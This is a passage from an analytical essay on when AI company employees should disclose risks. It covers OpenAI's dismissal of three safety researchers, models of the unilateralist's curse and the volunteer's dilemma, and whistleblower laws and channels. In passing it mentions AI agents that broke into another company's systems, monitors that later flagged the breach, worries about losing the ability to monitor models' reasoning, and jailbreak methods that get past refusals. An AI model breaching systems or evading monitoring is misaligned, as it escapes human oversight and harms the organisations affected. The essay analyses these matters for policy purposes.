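OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, its research leaders said the investigation had found a significant breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the researchers published. They said OpenAI was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Hindustan Times carried, that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

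The researchers gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them. Korbak wrote that the company had cited how he communicated with METR, but hadn't said what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed OpenAI had actually fired him for warning about losing the ability to monitor models' reasoning.

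Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers wrote in their joint letter that he had taken care "to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them", according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI had dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting work, and she said she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier. She said she later opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and didn't share its contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself.

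OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information it believes the researchers mishandled, who received it, or what the wider breach of trust was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty House Democrats had asked for answers by 13 November on what the three shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. The public also can't check the messages that disappeared, which might have supported either side.

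An employer can have good reasons to keep such details private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi generally sided with the researchers but accepted that OpenAI might have legal, ethical and practical reasons for not explaining itself. He also mentioned Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him exactly which action had led to his dismissal. In thezvi's view, this made the company look worse, so OpenAI may have learned to say less.

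The known facts fit several explanations. The researchers may have broken important rules, OpenAI may have used minor violations as a pretext for removing critics, or the company may have made an honest mistake. Balesni himself said that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reported.

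The case's implications for the argument about deference depend largely on whether the researchers followed the company's procedure. METR was authorised to receive at least some information, so Korbak's work with it wasn't a disclosure in the sense used here unless he went beyond what OpenAI had permitted. If Balesni's account is right, he did what a rule of deferring to the company would require, asking permission and removing the secrets, and still lost his job. Colleagues who believe him have less reason to use official channels. If OpenAI's account is right, the company enforced a rule that others must obey if a single party is to decide what gets disclosed.

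OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers asked it to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups. The company could easily settle this part of the disagreement by publishing the rules that applied in September, which it could do without revealing anyone's personnel record or any technical secret.

### Unheeded warnings and redacted findings

The dismissals don't show whether OpenAI's executives put commercial interests first, but a separate report suggests they sometimes did. In their letter, the House Democrats cited a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Constantin, the employees said the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that tests had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers also complained that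 OpenAI hadn't mentioned these warnings when it answered an earlier letter from them on 31 August.

OpenAI later said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is some evidence that better monitoring would have helped, and it supports the employees' warning, although detecting a known attack in a replay is easier than detecting a new one as it happens.

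A single warning that proved right doesn't establish a bias. Executives may have received many other warnings that came to nothing, which newspapers have little reason to report. But if the executives did answer as the Times reported, they weighed a safety concern against a release date. The same people could plausibly give the release date some weight when deciding whether an embarrassing test result is too dangerous to publish. California's attorney general made a broader accusation, not yet tested in court, in a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. He alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

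The company also has a say in what outside evaluators publish. According to Hindustan Times, METR said that OpenAI had redacted some findings from a pilot project in which METR and Redwood staff assessed the company's safety systems. Glaese's concern about intellectual property may explain the redactions, but readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret, a danger or an embarrassment.

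OpenAI has since accepted a limit on this power. In November, it signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, and said they would have "deep access" to its models and systems. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

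In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove an intellectual property hazard but can't object to embarrassment alone. This is an improvement, because the company can no longer treat every harm to itself as a reason for silence. But confidential information is still a broad category that can include the evidence behind an unfavourable finding. If OpenAI had misreported a refusal rate, for example, Apollo might be able to publish its conclusion but not the log that proved it.

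Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake, but it also gives the company some control over claims that are true but hard to prove. Employees may also withhold information from evaluators. After the dismissals, Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India.

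### Why a biased employer does not make an employee reliable

An employee who distrusts the company's judgment should give it less weight, but that distrust doesn't make the employee's own judgment better. Suppose disclosure is equally likely to be good (V* = +1) or bad (V* = −1). An employee who estimates that it would be good is initially 84% confident. Then an executive whose random errors are as large as the employee's says that disclosure would be too dangerous.

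| Executive's bias against disclosure | Employee's confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 1 unit | 73% |
| 2 units | 82% |
| Would object to any disclosure | 84% |

The more biased the executive is, the less their objection counts. Even ignoring it completely would only return the employee to 84%, the confidence they had before the executive spoke. Higher confidence would require evidence that the company objects more often to disclosures that would help the public than to those that would harm it. The company's anger isn't enough, because it would also be angry about a leak of dangerous technical details.

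Even the 84% figure does not account for the curse. If five employees each decide the company is too biased to trust and act on any estimate above zero, at least one of them will still make a harmful disclosure with V* = −1 about 58% of the time. The executive's financial interests do not reduce the employees' errors. Employees may also have their own biases, such as loyalty to a campaign or resentment after losing an internal argument.

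A company and an employee who disagree about a disclosure can both be wrong about what to do, because they usually have more than two options. In the case of the failed safety test, the company might keep everything secret to protect its product launch, leaving other developers unaware that their models have the same weakness. The fifth employee might then give a reporter the full method, which criminals could use before anyone had a fix. Both would have overlooked the option of sending the method privately to the developers who could repair their models and telling the public only that the test had failed.

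## Whether insiders already disclose too little

People who could each speak out alone may already stay silent too often. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this, and treat the principle of conformity as decisive only where the curse is stronger than the pressures that discourage people from acting alone. Where those pressures are stronger, a rule of deferring to the group would make the silence worse. An AI company employee who tells a regulator or a reporter about a risk may lose a job, friends and a large sum in company shares, so the pressures against disclosure could easily be stronger than the curse.

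### The Pentagon Papers and other remembered successes

Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that the world would have been better off if everyone in the past had followed their principle, because much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks and dissidents whom their contemporaries opposed. Their whistleblowing example is Ellsberg, who revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. His peers would probably have voted against the leak.

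"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, perhaps because the successes were rarer but more extreme. A harmful leak by an obscure official is less likely to enter the history books. This is a good reason to distrust a list of famous cases, but it doesn't show that acting alone did more harm than good overall, because a few enormous successes could outweigh many small failures.

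Another reply, already discussed, is to count the votes of a wider group. This may justify Ellsberg's leak, but it leaves open who should vote. Finally, "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" argues that the curse can be real even if acting alone has benefited humanity so far. Past scholars were probably far too deferential to authority. The curse pushed them towards acting on their own opinions, so it may have brought the amount of independent thought closer to the right level. This defends the theory, but it also implies that people who are still too deferential would do harm by following the principle.

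Bostrom and colleagues think science has changed since then. Scientists now win honours for being original and first, so little may hold them back, and the curse may be more dangerous in science than ever. That description fits an AI researcher who wants to publish a discovery, but not an employee who knows that the company has published a false safety figure, because revealing it would win no honours and could end the employee's career.

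*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that strong pressures against acting alone still exist almost everywhere. People conform by reflex and stay loyal to their friends. Dissenters may face prison, a lawsuit or a missed promotion, and it is hard to work out a better way of doing things. On this view, a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. The essay's heroes include Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It lists no failures alongside them, so Bostrom and colleagues' point about memory applies here too.

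The essay makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, where it says the potential harms are widely understood and altruists who act alone are "at most a minor factor". The claim about altruists is doubtful, because the staff of the *Progressive* published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb believing that it served the public.

A reader who commented on the essay explained Ellsberg's case differently. The model assumes that everyone aims at the common good, but many of the people who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed. If the reader is right, their silence was poor evidence that the leak was a mistake.

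Other commenters disagreed about whether history is a useful guide. One thought that a single invention could now end everything, so acting alone might be good until it suddenly causes a disaster. Another replied that people in every age could have made the same claim.

### A field without the usual safeguards

Armstrong thinks institutions usually contain the curse. In his example, a researcher's computer search finds a promising malaria drug but also flags possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to find such dangers. Markets, courts and universities can likewise make good use of people's biases and errors, so they don't need everyone to reason perfectly.

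He says this protection is weak in three situations: small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated fields and new technologies. In 2016, he thought that future AI would combine all three, though the AI of the time did not. Governments have since passed some AI laws, but OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems, so his description of future AI fits today's AI much better than it fit the AI of 2016.

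Armstrong's advice is mainly for those who launch a product. He thinks the inventors of leaded petrol should have taken much more care, because governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect pollution and nobody was likely to stop the inventors if they were wrong about the petrol's safety. He says the same of large technology companies that can deliver an innovation to a huge number of people at once, and warns them not to rely on their own first judgment.

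An AI company can therefore be the one acting alone when it releases a model with some dangerous ability. An employee who tells a regulator that the model failed its safety test brings in an outside judgment that the company's decision lacked. Armstrong doesn't discuss whistleblowers, but his argument implies that insider disclosure could be one of the missing safeguards.

Without safeguards, an insider's mistakes are also more dangerous. If an engineer wrongly posts a training method online, no later check will catch the error, whereas a reporter or regulator can still check a claim that the company misreported a test. Armstrong's argument therefore better supports disclosures that others can check before anything irreversible happens.

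### When everyone waits for someone else

People can also be less willing to speak when many others know the same thing. If 50 employees have read the same alarming test report, each may reasonably hope that one of the other 49 will take the risk of disclosing it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985.

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, sets out the standard version. Each of n people receives a benefit b if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. A person who acts is sure of getting b − c. A person who waits gets b, but only if one of the others acts. Suppose everyone acts with the same probability, p. Nobody can then gain by switching between acting and waiting when the two are worth the same:

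b − c = b × [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

The chance that nobody acts is therefore (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the loss from acting (c) is a fifth of the benefit (b), each of two people acts 80% of the time, and the chance that neither does is 4%. With ten people, each acts only about 16% of the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 17%. In still larger groups, that chance approaches c/b, or 20%.

Adding people makes action more likely in the unilateralist's curse but less likely in the volunteer's dilemma. The model of the curse assumes that speaking does the speaker no harm and that people disagree about whether it would do good. In the volunteer's dilemma, everybody agrees that somebody should speak, and they disagree only about who should bear the personal consequences. Insiders often face a mixture of the two.

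In experiments, groups produce a volunteer more often than this theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once, in groups of three, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group earned 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 or 8 euros. In groups of three, somebody volunteered 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher one. Each of the 16 larger groups had at least one volunteer, whereas the formula predicts none in about half the groups of 15 at the lower cost and in nearly four fifths at the higher one. Between 11% and 23% of people in the larger groups volunteered, far more than the theory predicted for the largest groups.

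*Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2019) also found that people gave less when others could give too, but that the recipient ended up better off. Even when someone does act, though, the help can come late. Kopányi-Peuker describes a study in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all of them. About 84% of the groups made the investment, but two thirds of those did so only in the last moments. An insider who waits for a colleague to speak first could end up speaking after the model is already on sale.

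These games leave out an important feature of whistleblowing, which is that the person who speaks up may not share in the benefit. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) tested this case in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*. One player proposed how to divide a pot of money whose size only the proposer and one or two insiders knew. When the pot was small, the insiders had a selfish reason to reveal its size, since outsiders might otherwise reject a fair offer because it looked too low. When the pot was large, only concern for the outsiders could explain speaking up.

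Close to 60% of insiders blew the whistle when nobody else could. When a second insider could also do so and altruism was the only motive, the share fell to 20%. If the two decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 1 − 0.8², or 36%, so outsiders would be better off with one insider than with two. When insiders also stood to gain, having a second one made no difference. An earlier version of the work, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility* (Grimm, Choo and colleagues, 2016), concluded that potential whistleblowers should see some gain for their own group. An AI employee who warns the public about a dangerous model rarely has a selfish reason to do so, and is therefore more like the insiders whose only motive was altruism.

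The pattern also appeared in a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, described in Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019). The more widely employees thought colleagues knew about a problem, the less willing they were to raise it. Experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults gave the same result, even after accounting for whether people felt safe and thought speaking would help. In *The voice bystander effect*, Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) expected the effect mainly where colleagues got on well with their managers and could easily raise the matter themselves, and their evidence supported this. They studied reports to management, not to outsiders. But if a hundred AI researchers each assume that someone has already told the executives, the executives may never hear of the problem, and the researchers may mistake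 their inaction for indifference.

In *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, Campos-Mercade (2020) argues that whether a group of witnesses is more likely to report something than a single witness depends on how many people would accept the personal burden of reporting. If most would, each member of a group can leave it to the others, so a lone witness is more likely to report. If few would, a larger group is more likely to include one of them, and that person has little reason to expect anyone else to report. In his experiment, players could pay 3 euros to give a stranger 5. He grouped them by how they had behaved when alone, and the results fitted this pattern. He also compared 80 studies of people who saw someone in need. A lone bystander was more likely to provide help in 40% of them, and a group in the other 60%. Groups were more likely to help unless a lone bystander would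 help about 80% of the time or more.

Suppose, in his model, that one witness in ten cares five times as much about the outcome as about the personal burden of speaking, and the others would never speak. A single witness then speaks 10% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten witnesses speaks is 65%. If nine in ten care that much, a single witness speaks 90% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten speaks is only 83%.

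By that reasoning, waiting for others probably matters most when insiders risk little by speaking, as with a routine report to a manager. When speaking could end an insider's career, that risk is a bigger obstacle than waiting for others, and having more insiders should help. The experiment by Choo and colleagues doesn't fit the rule well, since fewer than 80% of its lone insiders spoke, yet a pair would have been less likely to produce a disclosure.

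All of this evidence has limits. *Whistleblowing Paradigms* (Fischer and Gollwitzer, 2023) calls reproducing whistleblowing in a valid study important but challenging. Researchers have used invented scenarios, people's memories, staged situations and games played for money. A game can show that people rely on one another, but losing 8 euros is very different from losing a profession. Nobody has run such an experiment on the staff of an AI company.

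### What holds AI employees back

The clearest example of pressure on AI employees is the agreements that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit in Berlin, reports that the agreements barred staff from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreements existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The practice apparently went back to 2017, and by one estimate over 500 people may have signed.

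Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in 2024. He said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not. It also dropped the clause and promised to release most of those who had signed.

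The model of the curse predicts that if 500 people could each reveal something and nothing held them back, one of them would do so almost at once, even if disclosure did moderate harm. The terms of the OpenAI contract stayed largely unknown to the public for years. Some of those who signed may have had no wish to criticise the company, and few secrets are protected by a contract that must itself be kept secret. Still, the case shows that enough money can keep hundreds of people silent, even when any one of them could have revealed the terms.

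Companies have since changed some of these terms. Anthropic removed them from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against staff who raised safety concerns. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. In its January 2026 scores, as reported by AIWI, Anthropic got full marks for stating that such agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got seven out of ten, and Meta and xAI got zero because they had published no such assurance.

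Many employees may not know what their company allows. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, gave early results from an anonymous survey of AI company staff in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast episode:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did they know of the reporting policy their company says it has? | 55% did not |
| Could they judge how serious a risk is? | About half had low confidence |
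| Would the government understand a report and act on it? | None were confident |
| Could they name an organisation that supports whistleblowers? | Over 90% could not |

Koch gave no sample size, and the survey was still open. AIWI had sent links through its own network before publicly inviting responses, so the respondents were probably more interested in whistleblowing than their colleagues. That interest may have made them more distrustful of government. But it should also have made them more likely to know their employer's policy, so the share of all staff who don't know it could be higher than 55%.

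AIWI is running a newer survey that covers six companies. Coventry University helped develop it, and it includes trivial questions about the industry that only real insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report.

People who doubt their own judgment of risk may keep quiet, but if their doubt is justified, their estimates will vary more, which worsens the curse by making mistaken disclosures more likely. People who distrust official routes may also go to the press instead. Some respondents told AIWI that if something important happened, their only option would be to go straight to a journalist. Fear and ignorance may therefore reduce the number of disclosures while making the remaining ones more public and harder to undo.

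Evidence of retaliation consists mostly of individual stories. Koch acknowledged there is very little data, and he relied largely on what whistleblower support organisations had told him. He described a Google employee who lost their job after raising concerns about research misconduct and later reached a settlement. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, said OpenAI dismissed him from a project to test GPT-4 before its release because he took his concerns to the company's board. Both raised their concerns internally, so neither made a disclosure in the sense used here.

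Staff also have reason to think a company will look for the source of a leak. AIWI lists a February 2026 case in which OpenAI's security team reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT to find out which employees had access to leaked information, by comparing news stories with internal messages and documents. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that October, whatever the reason, probably made others more careful.

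Employees may not have much trust in their company's official channels either. Transformer points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company.

Still, AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders took concerns about AI companies to journalists anonymously, including six about OpenAI and five about xAI. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. AIWI also studied six named whistleblowers, all of whom had tried internal channels first. Three went on to found organisations. Another, Lukasz Krupski, won two legal cases after reporting safety problems at Tesla and received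 about £10,000, but he remains unemployed. AIWI chose these 22 cases from more than 70, so they can't show what share of insiders with a serious concern stayed silent.

Speaking out can also bring rewards. AIWI quotes a forum user who thought Kokotajlo's sacrifice had made him "a bit of a heroic figure" online. Praise from outsiders could encourage someone to disclose information when they believe it is right, even if they are mistaken.

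### Weighing the pressure against the curse

Suppose loyalty and fear lead every insider to undervalue each disclosure by the same amount. In the five-employee example, the chances of disclosure depend as follows on how strong that pressure is:

| Pressure against disclosure | Helpful (V* = +1), anyone may act | Helpful, majority decides | Harmful (V* = −1), anyone may act | Harmful, majority decides |
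|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nearly 100% | 97% | 58% | 3% |
| 1 unit | 97% | 50% | 11% | 0.01% |
| 2 units | 58% | 3% | 0.7% | almost zero |
| 3 units | 11% | 0.01% | almost zero | almost zero |

With no pressure, a majority vote prevents nearly all the harmful disclosures and loses few of the helpful ones. At one unit of pressure, as in the earlier example of employees with company stock, the vote does more harm than the curse, because the pressure already produces most of the restraint that the principle of conformity is meant to produce. At two or three units, the five disclose too little even when each is free to act alone, and a vote would prevent almost all disclosure.

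A larger group needs more pressure to offset the curse. If 100 people know, one unit of pressure still leaves a 90% chance that somebody makes the harmful disclosure. Two units reduce the chance to 13%, and helpful information still gets out almost every time.

Insiders can therefore roughly measure Bostrom and colleagues' condition by comparing the pressure with the best threshold for the group. If the pressure is smaller, each insider needs to add only the difference. For ten people, for example, the best threshold is about 1.5, so if they already undervalue disclosure by one unit, they should require another half unit of apparent benefit before disclosing, not another one and a half. If the pressure is larger than the threshold, they should disclose more readily than they feel inclined to.

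Nobody has measured the pressure on AI employees in these units, and it varies from person to person. Someone with savings and another job offer has less to fear than a new recruit whose visa depends on the company. If fear completely silences 95 of 100 insiders, the other five should be as cautious as any other group of five, because fear silenced people according to what they had to lose and did not correct the judgment of the rest.

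The condition therefore seems most likely to fail for evidence of misconduct that only a few people have. In the earlier example, six people know about the misreported test. The curse is weak in a group that small, some of the six may have taken part, and each could face serious consequences for speaking. If they also defer to one another, the false figure will probably go uncorrected. When hundreds of people know a dangerous technique, even strong pressure to stay silent may not offset the curse.

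### Why this does not justify leaking dangerous detail

If AI employees generally disclose too little, the shortage is of helpful disclosures, so not every leak moves the industry in the right direction. When staff too rarely reveal that safety figures are false, publishing a method for breaking into computer networks doesn't make up for that.

Insiders should also correct an estimate only by as much as pressure has distorted it. An insider who values a leak at −3 and suspects that loyalty has lowered the estimate by one unit should raise it to −2 and still stay silent. If an insider is afraid but the fear hasn't changed their estimate, they have nothing to correct. Fear can stop someone from making a disclosure they believe is right, but it isn't evidence that a disclosure they believe is wrong would do good.

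The risk of a harmful disclosure is higher for technical secrets, because more people tend to hold them. Without any pressure against disclosure, one of the thirty engineers in the earlier example would almost certainly publish the training method when V* = −1. One unit of pressure lowers that chance only to about 50%, so the engineers still need to be more cautious than their fear already makes them.

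Holding a company to account seldom requires disclosing dangerous information. In the case of the misreported test, the two refusal rates are enough. Kokotajlo made a similar distinction when he left OpenAI. He risked losing his shares to keep his right to criticise the company, but said he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. His disclosures about the exit terms embarrassed OpenAI and led it to change them, without giving anyone a technique to misuse.

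## Giving the decision to someone outside the company

An employee can report a failed safety test to a regulator without making it public. The regulator, rather than the employee or the company, then decides whether to investigate, demand a fix, publish part of the finding or take no action.

Suppose each of the five employees reports to one regulator whenever they think publication would do good, and the regulator publishes only if its own estimate is also above zero. The regulator judges no better than an employee, but it has no stake in the company. A harmful item (V* = −1) then becomes public 9% of the time instead of 58%, because at least one employee and the regulator must both make a mistake. A helpful item (V* = +1) becomes public 84% of the time. If the regulator's errors are half as large as an employee's, the harmful item becomes public 1.3% of the time and the helpful one 98%.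 These figures were calculated by extending Bostrom and colleagues' model and do not come from a source.

The number of insiders also matters much less. If a hundred people know about the harmful item, someone will almost certainly report it, but the chance of publication rises only to 16%, the regulator's error rate. Limiting reports to one recipient is therefore the kind of convention Bostrom and colleagues recommended when they advised people to defer to laws and customs. The calculation assumes that a confidential report does no harm in itself and that nobody is too afraid to send one.

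### What the law protects

The 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* proposed such routes before any law on AI provided them. Its signatories wanted companies to set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. They complained that existing whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", although many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated (Bullock and Arnold, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, 2025).

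By December 2026, California had met part of this request and Congress had not. The table lists the main rules and one American bill that isn't law.

| Rule | Who may receive a report | What the employee must reasonably believe | Is going to the press protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A government agency, or someone with authority in the company | The employer broke a law or regulation | No |
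| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | The developer poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or broke SB 53 | No |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of that Act | The company's own channel, or a public authority | The information is true and shows a breach of EU law | In some cases |
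| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Government officials, or someone in the company | The company broke federal law, mishandled a substantial and specific danger, or left a security hole | No |

SB 53 protects AI employees who report a danger that breaks no law, which California's older statute does not, but it covers few employees and few dangers. The danger must be a catastrophic risk, which threatens more than 50 people or a billion dollars of damage through one of a short list of causes, such as biological weapons or loss of control over a model. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* criticised an earlier draft of the bill for a similar list. Under that draft, an employee who knew that a model gave excellent advice on terrorist attacks with conventional explosives would probably have had no protection. For comparison, LawAI cites a broader Illinois statute, which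 protects employees in any industry who believe in good faith that their employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to health or safety.

Late amendments also narrowed who is eligible, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In the case of the misreported test, it would probably protect the engineer who ran it but not a salesperson who came across the log. Former staff don't qualify either. The federal bill would cover them and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

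Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company much like the one with the misreported test. The company's new model can plan devastating cyberattacks, the model's safeguards are easy to get around, and the company publicly misrepresents its test results. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether this was illegal. SB 53 has since forbidden materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee who reports that the company gave a false refusal rate now has a good case if the refused requests were dangerous enough. The failed safety test is harder to bring under the law, because the company has said nothing false about it and the employees would have to argue that the method could cause harm on SB 53's scale.

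American trade secret law adds a reason to leave technical detail out of a report. LawAI explains that since 2016 people have been immune from liability for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, and includes the training method, could still be sued.

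None of the American rules in the table protects an employee who goes to a newspaper. This makes sense as a guard against the curse, because an insider can choose among many newspapers and a story can't be withdrawn. Bullock and Arnold defend the federal bill's restriction for a different reason, that a broader law might let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. But the restriction leaves an employee whose report goes unanswered with no protected next step.

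The EU Directive deals with this by setting an order for the routes. Employees may go public if they have reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach. According to Transformer, the EU launched a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in late 2025. The protection against dismissal is most useful to staff who work in Europe.

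If an authority does nothing because nobody opened the report, its silence is no evidence about V*, and an insider who goes public is in the same position as before reporting. If it does nothing because officials studied the report and concluded that publication would do harm, going public lets the most optimistic insider make the decision again. The Directive requires authorities to tell the employee what they have done, which should help the employee distinguish these cases.

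A law against retaliation also helps only employees who can show that it happened. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Koch runs AIWI and all three argue for a stronger law, but they are right that outsiders can hardly ever prove why a company dismissed someone.

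The federal bill is unlikely to pass soon. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is unclear what the new majority will do about AI.

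Congress could also weaken California's protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes a House package that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. One sponsor's office said it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The June draft included its own whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, so employees in California might exchange state protections for federal ones. Whether they would be better or worse protected depends on the bill's text, which the House had not yet debated.

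### What company channels add

An internal reporting channel leaves the decision with the company, but it can correct a factual mistake, such as the earlier confusion over two scoring rules, before anyone outside hears of it.

OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. Transformer found the policy general, with few specific guarantees for employees who use it. In late 2025, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to become the second. Meta and Alphabet did not respond when it asked whether they would do the same. Koch wanted companies to also publish how often staff use the channel and what comes of their reports. OpenAI had not committed to this, and it was unclear whether Anthropic's policy would include such a commitment.

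Those statistics would help an insider interpret colleagues' silence. If a company reported that thirty people had used its channel in a year and that two product launches had changed as a result, an employee would know that colleagues who had said nothing publicly may have spoken up internally. Without the figures, the employee couldn't tell a channel that works from one that nobody trusts.

SB 53 now requires large developers, at a minimum, to let covered employees report anonymously, give them monthly updates on their reports, and inform officers and directors every quarter. An employee whose report is ignored therefore finds out sooner than before and has a record to show the attorney general.

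### Asking an expert without revealing the secret

AIWI lets insiders ask an independent expert a question without revealing confidential facts. One of the five employees could ask whether a method that gets past one model's refusals usually works on models that people have already downloaded. The expert could answer from published research without knowing which company or model was involved.

Consulting an expert improves the insider's judgment but leaves the decision with the insider. Suppose the expert is as accurate as the insider, their errors are independent, and the insider averages the two opinions. The chance of wrongly favouring a disclosure with V* = −1 then falls from 15.9% to 7.9%. If each of the five employees consults a different expert, the chance that at least one makes the harmful disclosure falls from 58% to 34%. If they all consult the same expert, it falls to 24%, because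 the five averaged opinions differ less and the highest is less extreme.

Asking an outside expert probably helps less in practice. An expert who is asked a general question will answer about the typical case, and a particular failed test may not be typical. The insider also chooses what to leave out, and someone who already favours disclosure may describe the situation in a way that invites agreement. Asking several experts and remembering the most encouraging answer makes the problem worse.

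An employee can sometimes tell a lawyer more than they can tell a technical expert, because the trade secret immunity covers confidential disclosures to an attorney about a suspected violation of the law. But a lawyer can advise only on whether a disclosure is legal and how to make it safely. Someone who knows the technology has to judge whether criminals could use the method.

### A committee that has to give reasons

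*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes that researchers who want to withhold part of a safety study because it is an information hazard should need approval from a review committee. The committee includes the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer who took no part in the study, and at least one outside expert.

The committee fills in and signs a template with five parts:

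1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger.
4. How much to release, on a scale that runs from full publication through redaction and sharing with vetted outsiders to delayed release.
5. A date or condition for looking at the decision again.

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log records what kinds of material the committee withheld, and the members sign the entry by name. Anyone can then challenge the restriction, which triggers a second review by a committee in which at least half the members must have had no part in the first decision.

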